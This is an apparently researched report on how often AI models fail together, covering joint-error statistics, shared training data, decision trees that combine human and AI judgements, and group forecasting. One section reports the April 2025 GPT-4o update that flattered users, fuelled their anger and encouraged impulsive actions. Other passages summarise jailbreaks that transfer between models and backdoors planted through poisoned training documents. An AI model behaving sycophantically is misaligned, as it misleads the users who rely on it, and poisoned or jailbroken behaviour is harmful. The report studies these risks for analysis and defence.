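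chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that a pair of models gives way to a newer pair that is more accurate but also more correlated:

| | Each model wrong | Error correlation | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 30% | 0.3 | 15.3% | 9% |
| Newer pair | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 1% |

The newer pair has almost two thirds fewer joint failures than the older pair, so its users are safer. But assuming independence would underestimate the newer pair's joint failures more than fivefold, compared with less than twofold for the older pair. Warnings that better models make more similar mistakes can therefore be true even as the number of shared mistakes falls.

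Preference training can raise or lower the chance that two runs of a model are both wrong. At 70 billion parameters, Tulu 3's runs became more correlated, but its accuracy also rose from 68 to 78 percent. By the formula, the chance that two runs are both wrong fell from about 20 to 18 percent. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose only from 64 to 67 percent, and the chance that both are wrong rose from about 25 to 29 percent.

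Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. They had the models judge true and false statements and recorded how often two models accepted the same false one. In one set of tests, they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so choosing accurate models mattered much more than choosing models from different families.

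People often use one AI model to check another, but a checker that shares a mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because the judges marked wrong answers as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent of the time. On a version of the test with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored only 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

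The joint failure rate is hard to measure where nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly get round this by asking models about opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, and an observer can see this without being able to do the arithmetic. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true one. The test then shows a joint failure rate of at least 6 percent, while the real rate is 10 percent. It misses shared errors where either model also rejects the true statement, so a low score does not prove that the models are safe.

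How often every model fails at once also limits what combining them can achieve. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Chen that this rate caps the gain from voting or from sending each case to the most suitable model. Kohli's judges all failed on the same 5.1 percent of items, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right more than 94.9 percent of the time. The limit is the same whether they failed because the items were hard or because they shared a flaw.

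Explaining why models fail together, or predicting what would change if they were different, requires a baseline. A regulator who wants to blame joint failures on a shared supplier has to rule out that the cases were just hard. A researcher who claims that models are becoming more alike has to account for changes over the same period in the models' accuracy and in the exams used to test them. A hospital considering replacing one of its two diagnostic models faces a similar question, since a new model won't help with scans that no model can read. But the hospital can avoid the argument over baselines by running the candidate on its own past cases and counting how often the new pair misses the same disease.

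## Do AI errors become more alike under novel conditions or attack?

Kohli's judges and the models on the public leaderboards answered ordinary test questions. People may need advice most when a case is unlike any they have seen, such as the first patients with a new disease. If models' errors become more alike in such cases, the figures from ordinary tests understate the danger there.

Models can fail together more often without their errors becoming more alike. Unfamiliar cases usually cause more errors, and more errors mean more joint failures even among independent models. When error rates are very high, joint failures are unavoidable. By a classical bound that Gorbett and colleagues use, two models that are each wrong on 70 percent of cases must both be wrong on at least 40 percent, however different they are.

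The dependence between the models' errors may also change. It has increased if, when one model fails, the others are more likely to fail too on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, by more than the higher error rate would explain.

### More errors with the same dependence

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe language models' errors with a one-factor model, which separates the two changes. Each language model gets a hidden score on each case:

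score = √c × shared part + √(1 − c) × own part

The shared part is the same for every model, and each model's own part varies independently. Both parts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so c is the correlation between two models' scores. A model fails when its score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes cases harder without changing c.

If c is 0.5 and all the models are equally accurate, the results are:

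| Each model wrong | Both of two wrong | Second wrong when the first is | Error correlation | Majority of a very large panel wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% | 13% | 0.12 | 0.05% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 24% | 0.20 | 1% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 32% | 0.25 | 3.5% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 44% | 0.29 | 12% |
| 40% | 24% | 60% | 0.33 | 36% |

The dependence is the same in every row, but the error correlation almost triples. A researcher who compared error correlations on familiar and unfamiliar cases could wrongly conclude that the models had become more dependent. A researcher who instead measured how much one model's failure raises the other's chance of failing could conclude the opposite. That chance rises to 13 times its usual level when the error rate is 1 percent, but only 1.5 times when it is 40 percent.

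Either way, users get less reliable answers. A very large panel cuts the error rate to 1 percent when each model is wrong 5 percent of the time, but only to 36 percent when each is wrong 40 percent of the time. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers would get below that 36 percent.

The artefact may appear in Kohli's results. The judges' average error correlation was about 0.30 on items where people largely agreed, compared with 0.39 overall. If the judges made fewer mistakes on those items, that alone could explain much of the gap.

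Economists met the same problem in financial crises, when stock markets in different countries seem to move together more closely than usual. Suppose that market B always moves by half as much as market A, plus independent fluctuations. If A's movements are typically as large as those fluctuations, the correlation between the markets is 0.45. If a crisis triples the size of A's movements, the correlation rises to 0.83, even though B responds to A as before.

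Forbes and Rigobon (2002), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, corrected for this effect in the American crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. The uncorrected correlations between several countries' markets had risen, as if the markets had become more closely linked. After the correction, Forbes and Rigobon found virtually no increase and concluded that the markets had been strongly linked all along.

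The correction depends on assumptions, and other economists disputed the result. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia applied a more general test to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997 and found stronger links for 5 of 17 countries. Rigobon later warned in *Contagion, spillover and interdependence* that unmeasured common causes and the markets' effects on one another also bias such estimates, by amounts that change over time. The artefact can therefore explain part of an apparent rise in correlation, but there may also be a real rise.

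The one-factor model can also underestimate how often all the models in a large panel are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. The one-factor model, fitted to the errors of pairs of models, predicted 2.1 percent. It was accurate for two models, but the gap grew as Chen added more. On a harder set, all the models failed on 13 of 298 problems, again well above the prediction.

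Chen attributes this to problems that every model gets wrong. If 5 percent of cases are like this and each model errs independently on 10 percent of the rest, two models both fail on about 6 percent of all cases, and ten all fail on about 5 percent. Adding more models can't lower the figure below 5 percent, whereas in the one-factor model it would keep falling towards zero. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often three or more models all fail. If unfamiliar conditions make cases where every model fails more common, a study that measures only pairs may miss much of the change.

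### A group missing from everyone's data

Models can all fail on the same unfamiliar case because they learned from the same incomplete data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse this with the example of a rare group of qualified people, such as creditworthy applicants with an unusual work history. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of its members with probability

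(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to the group and each lender trains its model on 1,000 past applicants. The chance that a sample contains nobody from the group is 37 percent. If ten lenders share one sample, that is also the chance that none of them has any evidence about the group. If each has its own sample, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

A model without evidence might still guess correctly, so Cohen and colleagues also have to show that guessing doesn't solve the lenders' problem. In their proof, only one of many types of case deserves a yes, and nobody knows in advance which. A model whose sample lacks that type has seen only cases that deserve a no. It can say yes to a few unseen types, but saying yes to many would make it wrong too often to count as accurate. As long as there aren't too many models, the chance that none of them says yes to the right type is therefore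 about one half or more. If each model may be wrong on at most 1 percent of cases, the proof covers up to 49 models.

This gives a lower bound on how much data the models need. Reducing the chance that they all fail on a particular case to γ may require an amount of data proportional to log(1/γ). In the lending example, it takes about 4,600 records to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1 percent, and about 13,800 to reduce it to one in a million. Training more models on the original 1,000 records does not reduce this chance.

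The harm comes from replacing ten samples with a single sample of 1,000 records, not from sharing data in itself. If the ten lenders pooled their separate samples into one set of 10,000 records, the chance that all of them missed the group would still be 1 in 22,000, and each lender would be far less likely to miss it than with its own 1,000 records.

The formula also holds only if the group is missing by chance. If its members never appear in the source, perhaps because they have never had a bank account, collecting more records from that source won't help. The same is true of a disease that appeared after developers had collected their data. Much of what people call novelty is like this, and in those cases the logarithmic bound is too optimistic.

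Retraining on the same data helps only with errors that depend on random choices made during training, such as a network's starting values. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a certain applicant. If the error depends entirely on which records are in the training sample, five models trained on the same sample are all wrong 10 percent of the time. If it depends entirely on the random choices, all five are wrong only once in 100,000 times.

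For cases in between, Cohen and colleagues rely on a property called replicability. A training method has it to degree r if, with the same random choices, two independent samples lead to the same answer on any given case with probability at least 1 − r. Let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about the case, and suppose it is below one half. Then for at least a share 1 − √r of samples, the chance that k retrained models are all wrong is at most

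(2q + √r)ᵏ

If q is 10 percent and r is 1 percent, five models are all wrong at most 0.24 percent of the time, for at least 90 percent of samples. The models make different mistakes because the random choices, rather than the sample, determine those mistakes. But replicability requires a lot of data, so for a modest number of models Cohen and colleagues find it more efficient to collect a larger dataset and give each model a separate part.

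Companies that adapt the same pretrained model can also share a flaw, even if they use different data. Suppose two pretrained models are available, and on a certain case products built on one fail 2 percent of the time and products built on the other fail 38 percent of the time. If three companies each choose a model at random, all three products fail 0.8 percent of the time. If they all use the same randomly chosen model, all three fail 2.7 percent of the time. These results are purely mathematical, so they show how novel cases could cause joint failures but not how often this happens.

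### Do models guess differently when they know nothing?

Novelty could also make errors less alike. A model that has learned nothing about a case has to guess, and different models might guess differently, whereas on familiar topics they repeat the same popular misconceptions.

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested how models guess by having 13 of them write four-option multiple-choice questions about concepts that didn't exist, in 17 subjects from physics to religion. The model that wrote each question marked one option as correct. Independent guessing would match that option 25 percent of the time, but models answering one another's questions matched it 54 percent of the time. When the model writing the question first wrote a textbook paragraph about the invented concept, which the other models didn't see, the figure rose to 86 percent.

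Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. The wording contained some clues, such as the intended answer often being the longest, but none of the clues they tested was enough to explain the models' scores. This is good evidence that models of that generation did not guess independently. It is weaker evidence about how models respond to genuinely new problems, because AI models also wrote the questions, and a problem such as a new disease would not contain clues in a style familiar to them.

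Even when models guess differently, they can all be wrong, and the risk depends on the question format. If 50 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million. If they write their own answers, they can give 50 different answers that are all wrong. Chen compared the two formats on the same 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model was right on practically every question when the models could choose from options. When they had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model got wrong, although the five AI judges that marked these answers may have shared mistakes of their own. Multiple-choice exams can therefore hide ignorance that all the models share. When the wrong answers vary, a user who compares them can still see that the models may not know.

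Forecasting questions are another way to test models on answers they haven't learned. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after excluding suspected leaks, so not knowing the outcome evidently didn't make the errors less alike. But errors in probability forecasts tend to be correlated anyway, because every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50 percent have perfectly correlated errors, so the high figure doesn't prove that the models reason alike.

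In Chen's results for 15 models, the average error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of four easier exams and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro, even though the best model's accuracy fell from 92 to 85 percent. All 15 models failed together on about 3 percent of questions in each. If dependence stayed constant, the one-factor model would predict a higher correlation on the harder exam, so these results count against the idea that difficulty always makes models' errors more alike. However, combining four exams of unequal difficulty raises the correlation for the easier mixture, and a hard question isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one.

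Researchers can control unfamiliarity better with images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that image models that were more accurate under familiar conditions were usually also more accurate under new ones. This pattern helps predict how many errors a model will make, but not whether another model will make the same ones.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared errors on pictures of everyday objects under increasing blur, noise and other distortion. It tested whether people got the same pictures wrong as each other, and as 31 image models, more often than their accuracy would predict. The overlap between people's errors held steady or rose slightly under mild distortion. It generally fell under severe distortion and was lowest when people could no longer recognise the objects. The overlap between models and people also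 fell, and for one older type of network it approached zero under heavy blur or noise.

Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion makes the same pictures ambiguous to all observers and leads them to the same wrong answer, whereas severe distortion leaves each observer to guess. If the same pattern holds between AI models, their errors would become more alike in slightly unfamiliar conditions and less alike in very strange ones. However, some of this rise and fall may be an artefact of the error rate. In the one-factor model, the error correlation is highest when half the answers are wrong and falls as errors approach 100 percent, even though the dependence stays constant.

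The experiment also didn't test whether two models misidentified the same pictures. The nearest evidence is that models of the same type resembled people in similar ways across the distortions, and this grouping by type was stronger when the distortion was severe. Using several types of network may therefore protect more against shared errors in very unfamiliar conditions than in ordinary ones.

None of these studies settles the question for language models. A direct test would give the same models matched sets of familiar and unfamiliar questions, require written answers instead of multiple choice, and estimate c separately for each set.

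### When an attacker chooses the cases

Ordinary failure rates describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose the inputs. If two models are both wrong on the same one input in a million, this hardly matters in normal use, but an attacker who finds that input can submit it again and again. A low error correlation on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee security, which depends more on whether the models share any flaw and how hard it is to find.

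A flaw is also worth more to an attacker when more people use the same model. If a flaw costs $50,000 to find and earns $10 from each user, attacking a model with 1,000 users loses money, but attacking one with a million users can earn almost $10 million. If those million users were spread over ten models with no flaws in common, the attacker would have to find ten flaws to reach them all. However, the developer of a single model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but only after discovering it.

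Using separate models gives incomplete protection, because an attack developed on one can also work on another. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that slightly altered pictures that fooled one image classifier often fooled others, including some with a different design or different training data. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on openly available language models could also get past the safeguards of commercial chatbots. The attacks often worked against GPT-3.5 but succeeded in only about 2 percent of attempts against Claude 2. These models are now old, so the success rates are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Still, the large difference shows that we can't assume an attack developed on one model will work on another, or that it will fail.

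Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where developers collect their training data, could give many models the same flaw. If planted pages make up a share p of a source, a developer who collects n pages at random avoids them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for missing a rare group. Collecting more data therefore makes a developer more likely to include planted pages as well as rare groups.

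Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden flaw in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment does not show how often the same planted material would reach several companies' models and survive each company's filtering. That determines whether poisoning would make those models fail together.

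## How one adviser's mistakes reach the people who use it

A flaw in a model does harm only when people act on it. Suppose a chatbot has learned something false about a common symptom, and a million people ask about it. If 90 percent of the answers contain the mistake, 20 percent of the people who read it believe it, and half of those act on it, 90,000 people do the wrong thing. Halving any of the three percentages halves that number.

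Each step from flaw to action can fail:

- A flaw in the model: the developer may find it before release, but only by running a test that looks for that kind of flaw.
- The same flaw in many answers: people may use different models, or ask in a way that avoids the mistake. Asking the same model again rarely helps.
- People accepting the answer: they may know better, check elsewhere, or have already settled on an answer of their own.
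- Actions at about the same time: if people act at different times, the first bad results can warn the rest.

When people start using an adviser can matter as much as whether they believe it. Suppose 1,000 clinics adopt a flawed tool on the same day, each mistreats one patient a week because of it, and the fault takes three weeks to show. By then, 3,000 patients have been mistreated. If 50 of the clinics start a month before the others, the fault shows after 150 patients have been mistreated, and the other clinics can avoid it.

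### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a faulty update reached ChatGPT's users within two days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to 29 April. In it, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used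 ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the release. The update did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, and relied on their reaction when deciding to release it. The trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. Releasing a model in stages protects users only if someone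 checks for the relevant faults during the early stages. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a launch.

Because users relied on a single model, the repair was also fast. OpenAI could restore the old version for everybody within about five days of the first release, without persuading anyone to install anything.

In this episode, one change reached a very large number of people, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many believed the flattery or acted on it. Flattery also causes less uniform errors than a false fact does. A model may encourage both an investor who expects a share to rise and one who expects it to fall. Their errors don't become more alike, although both lose a chance to be corrected. Users share an error when most of them already lean the same way. If most people overrate their own business plans, a model that praises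 every plan leaves that bias in place and makes them more likely to act on it.

### Did human forecasters follow the models?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for evidence that people absorb AI models' errors. The study used Metaculus, a website that combines members' estimates of the chances of future events into a community forecast. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of about 0.77, so a forecaster who switched between them would mostly have met the same mistakes. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

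To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But news during those months would have moved good forecasters towards the eventual outcome anyway, and the models' answers leaned the same way. Spiro separated the two influences with the equation

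change in forecast = constant + b₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + b₂ × (model's forecast − old forecast)

The estimate of b₁ was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate of b₂, the models' own pull, was 0.023, which is not statistically significant. At that estimate, the community moved about 0.2 points towards the models' forecast when that forecast was 10 points higher than its own. The 95 percent confidence interval for this movement runs from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

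This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. If their true influence were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23 percent of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but with the same scatter in the data, a study would need about 1,300 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Metaculus members also had little reason to copy a model. The community's average squared error was 0.084, about half the 0.161 of the best of the three models. The community forecast is a median, so a few members who copied a model would hardly have moved it. People with less experience, or with access to the much stronger models of late 2026, might defer more to a model.

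The dates are a more serious problem. Spiro ran the models in 2025, and GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but the later community forecasts could date from as early as February 2023. The study therefore measures how far forecasts moved towards the answers of models that forecasters mostly couldn't yet use. It could detect AI influence only if the chatbots of early 2023 had similar biases.

Spiro also compared the biases of people and models in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the two already correlated closely (0.87). In technology, for example, both overestimated the probability of events by 25 percentage points. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, but that figure is based on only 60 questions, and the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, and that AI confirming old errors is a greater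 danger than AI introducing new ones.

That is plausible, but a correlation across five subjects is weak evidence. The people and the models also forecast the same events, so if unusually few of the 16 technology events from before ChatGPT happened, both would look too optimistic even if neither had learned from the other. If Spiro is right, though, people will have trouble catching inherited biases when they decide whether to accept advice, because they rarely question what they already agree with.

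### When people see other people's estimates

Experiments on how people influence one another give a better idea of what a common adviser might do to a group. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students worked in groups of 12, estimated each answer five times, and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

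When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so the group would have been a less reliable guide for an outsider.

Lorenz and colleagues overstated the harm when they concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the crowd error stays the same, the average individual error falls by the same amount as diversity. The typical student therefore benefited from seeing the other estimates. The finding about confidence is more worrying, because the students took their growing agreement as evidence that they were right.

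Other researchers doubted that the groups had gained nothing. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) called the result surprising, since earlier work had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement. Becker also reports a larger experiment, which Becker, Brackbill and Centola had published in 2017.

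They placed 1,040 people in online networks of 40. Each person made an estimate, then twice saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In half of the networks, everybody had the same number of connections. In those networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43 percent, but error also fell, by 10 percent for the group's mean, 12 percent for its median and 23 percent for individuals. Another 320 people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's, and their group averages did not improve.

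The mean improved because people who started out more accurate changed their estimates less, so the group moved towards them. Losing diversity did no harm here because the estimates that disappeared were mostly the less accurate ones.

In the other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anybody else, and the group moved towards that person's estimate. The error of the group's mean estimate fell by 43 percent when this pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away. Over all the questions, there was no reliable change in the error. This central person is the closest human parallel to a shared adviser, although a good AI model would pull a group towards the truth more often than a person picked at random.

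Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence sometimes helps even when the influential person is no expert. Their model of a group's estimate is

ω × central person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all the estimates

where ω (omega) is the extra weight on the central person. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 110 and 520. The average is 200. If ω is one half, the group's estimate becomes 140, 145, 155 or 360, depending on who is at the centre. In three cases out of four it is closer to the truth than the plain average, because it dilutes one wild guess. When estimates are less skewed, equal influence does better.

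This result depends on counting how often the group gets closer. In the example, the average squared error nearly doubles because the fourth case has so large an error. When everyone's estimates are independent draws from the same distribution, giving extra weight to a randomly chosen person never lowers the expected squared error. Taking the median, which is 100 here, limits the effect of the wild guess without giving anyone extra weight.

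### Judging first, or judging separately

An organisation can limit an AI model's influence on its staff by having them judge each case before they see the model's answer. One way to do this is the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI model judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

If a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

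pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The first term is the chance that the first person and the AI are both right. The second is the chance that the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third is the chance that the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. On average, the tree needs 2 − [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)] people per case.

The table compares the tree with other arrangements when p is 70 percent and a is 80 percent. The person with AI advice accepts the advice in 34 percent of the cases where it would correct a mistake and in 20 percent of those where it would introduce one. In the three-person majority, the third person joins only when the first two disagree.

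| Arrangement | Wrong overall | Wrong when the AI is wrong | People per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| One person with AI advice | 25% | 44% | 1 |
| Three-person majority | 22% | 22% | 2.4 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 17% | 51% | 1.4 |
| AI alone | 20% | 100% | 0 |

The tree makes the fewest mistakes overall, but when the AI is wrong, the tree does worse than any arrangement except the AI alone. If many hospitals used the tree with the same AI, most patients would be better off, but a flaw in the AI would still cause many mistakes at once.

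The acceptance rates in the table come from real decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

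People with advice did worse mainly because they stuck to their first answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34 percent of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. Sticking to their answers helped when the AI disagreed and was wrong. They kept their right answer 80 percent of the time, whereas the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. The second person hadn't seen the AI's answer, so people evidently found many of the same cases hard as the AI did.

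As in the table, the tree was less accurate than people with advice when the AI was wrong. The gap was about 12 percentage points, whereas the tree was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. At those rates, the tree loses its overall advantage if the AI's accuracy drops below about 53 percent. The AI systems in these data were right 77 percent of the time, but accuracy could fall that far on unfamiliar cases.

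The tree still beat AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons when the advice came with explanations, and lost in three. All three losses were on a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51 percent of the time on that task, so the second person's judgment was little better than chance. The extra work the tree requires is therefore best given to a good second judge, and Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for the disputed cases.

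*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the majority answer of three people on six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more similar to one another's than to the machine's, which is one reason to replace a second human opinion with a machine's.

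However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six. If errors were independent, people who are right 70 percent of the time would improve on any machine that is right less than about 84 percent of the time, but shared errors shrink that range. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy might therefore use the machine alone, but then nobody would catch its mistakes, and the law often requires a human to decide.

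The trees in both papers combine answers that people had already given in other experiments. In a working hospital, the second doctor would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might guess which answer was the AI's. A live trial could therefore give different results.

### Does a second model restore independence?

A second AI model costs much less than a second person. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use several AI advisers at once. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 yes/no predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people without advice.

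Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from about 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. Five advisers did no better than three. When the five split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate.

Agreement among the AIs had a strong effect on people who had started with the right answer. The table shows how often they gave it up when most of a three-member panel was wrong:

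| Task | Panel split two to one | Panel unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40% | 79% |
| Reoffending | 25% | 58% |
| Dating | 35% | 68% |

The rates varied widely between participants, but they can determine whether a group votes for the right answer. By the rule for opinion leaders, a majority vote in a large group of people who are each right 64 percent of the time can overrule a mistaken adviser only if fewer than about 22 percent of those with the right answer would give it up. The 20 percent in *Beyond AI advice* is just below that limit, but every figure in the table is above it. One dissenting AI helped, though not always enough. In panels of five AIs, a single dissenter cut the share of people who switched to the majority's answer from 67 to 38 percent on reoffending and from 65 to 42 percent on dating.

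Tsuchiya and Baba used simple programs called decision trees as advisers and chose them so that their answers would vary. Commercial language models are more often wrong on the same questions, so a user who consults several of them will see less disagreement and more unanimous mistakes.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82 percent of questions, and only 1.2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their error correlation is 0.5, they agree on 91 percent, and 6 percent of those answers are wrong. The second model is still worth consulting, since it disagrees with 45 percent of the first one's mistakes, but somebody has to decide which model is right on the 9 percent of questions where they disagree.

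If everybody consults the same two models, everybody shares the mistakes that both models make, so users' errors are not independent even if the models' errors are. Users' errors become less alike only if different people rely on different models. Suppose 1,000 doctors each follow one model without question. If they all follow the same one, there is a 10 percent chance that all of them are wrong about a given condition. If half of them follow each of the two correlated models, that chance falls to 5.5 percent, but the chance that at least 500 are wrong rises to 14.5 percent. The expected number of mistaken doctors is 100 either way.

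## An accurate common adviser against an independent crowd

People who follow the same adviser share its mistakes, but they may still do better than people who judge separately if the adviser is accurate enough. How accurate it must be depends on whether the group averages its members' judgements, votes, acts on each one separately, or needs only one member to succeed.

### One pooled estimate

Let A be the adviser's expected squared error, which is its squared bias plus the variance of its noise. By the formula for expected crowd error, the adviser beats the average of n people if

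A < B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n

where B is the people's average bias, V their average noise variance and C their average covariance. As the crowd grows, the right-hand side falls towards B² + C. If A is no larger than that, the adviser wins at any crowd size. Otherwise it wins only while

n < (V − C)/(A − B² − C)

Suppose each person's noise is typically 20 units. The table shows the typical error of the crowd's average, which is the square root of its expected squared error.

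| People | No bias, independent errors | Bias of 5, error correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 8.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 8.1 |

Five unbiased, independent people are enough to beat an adviser with a typical error of 10, but it takes 11 people if they have the modest bias and correlation in the last column. An adviser with a typical error of 8 beats a crowd of any size with that bias and correlation, but loses to seven unbiased, independent people.

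A includes the adviser's bias. If AI models have learned people's biases from their training data, as Spiro suspects, replacing the crowd with a model doesn't remove those biases. The model is then more accurate only if it has less noise than the crowd's average.

### A vote

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes/no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's theorem, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time is much more accurate than any single voter but much less accurate than the majority.

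Now let each voter follow the adviser with some fixed probability and otherwise judge alone.

| Chance of following the adviser | Each voter right | Majority of 101 right | Majority of 10,001 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 61% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1/6 | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 66% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

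If voters follow the adviser half the time, each becomes 10 points more accurate, but the majority becomes 18 points less accurate. When the adviser is wrong, each voter has only a 30 percent chance of being right. The 101 voters then outvote the adviser less than once in 10,000 times, so the majority is almost never right unless the adviser is.

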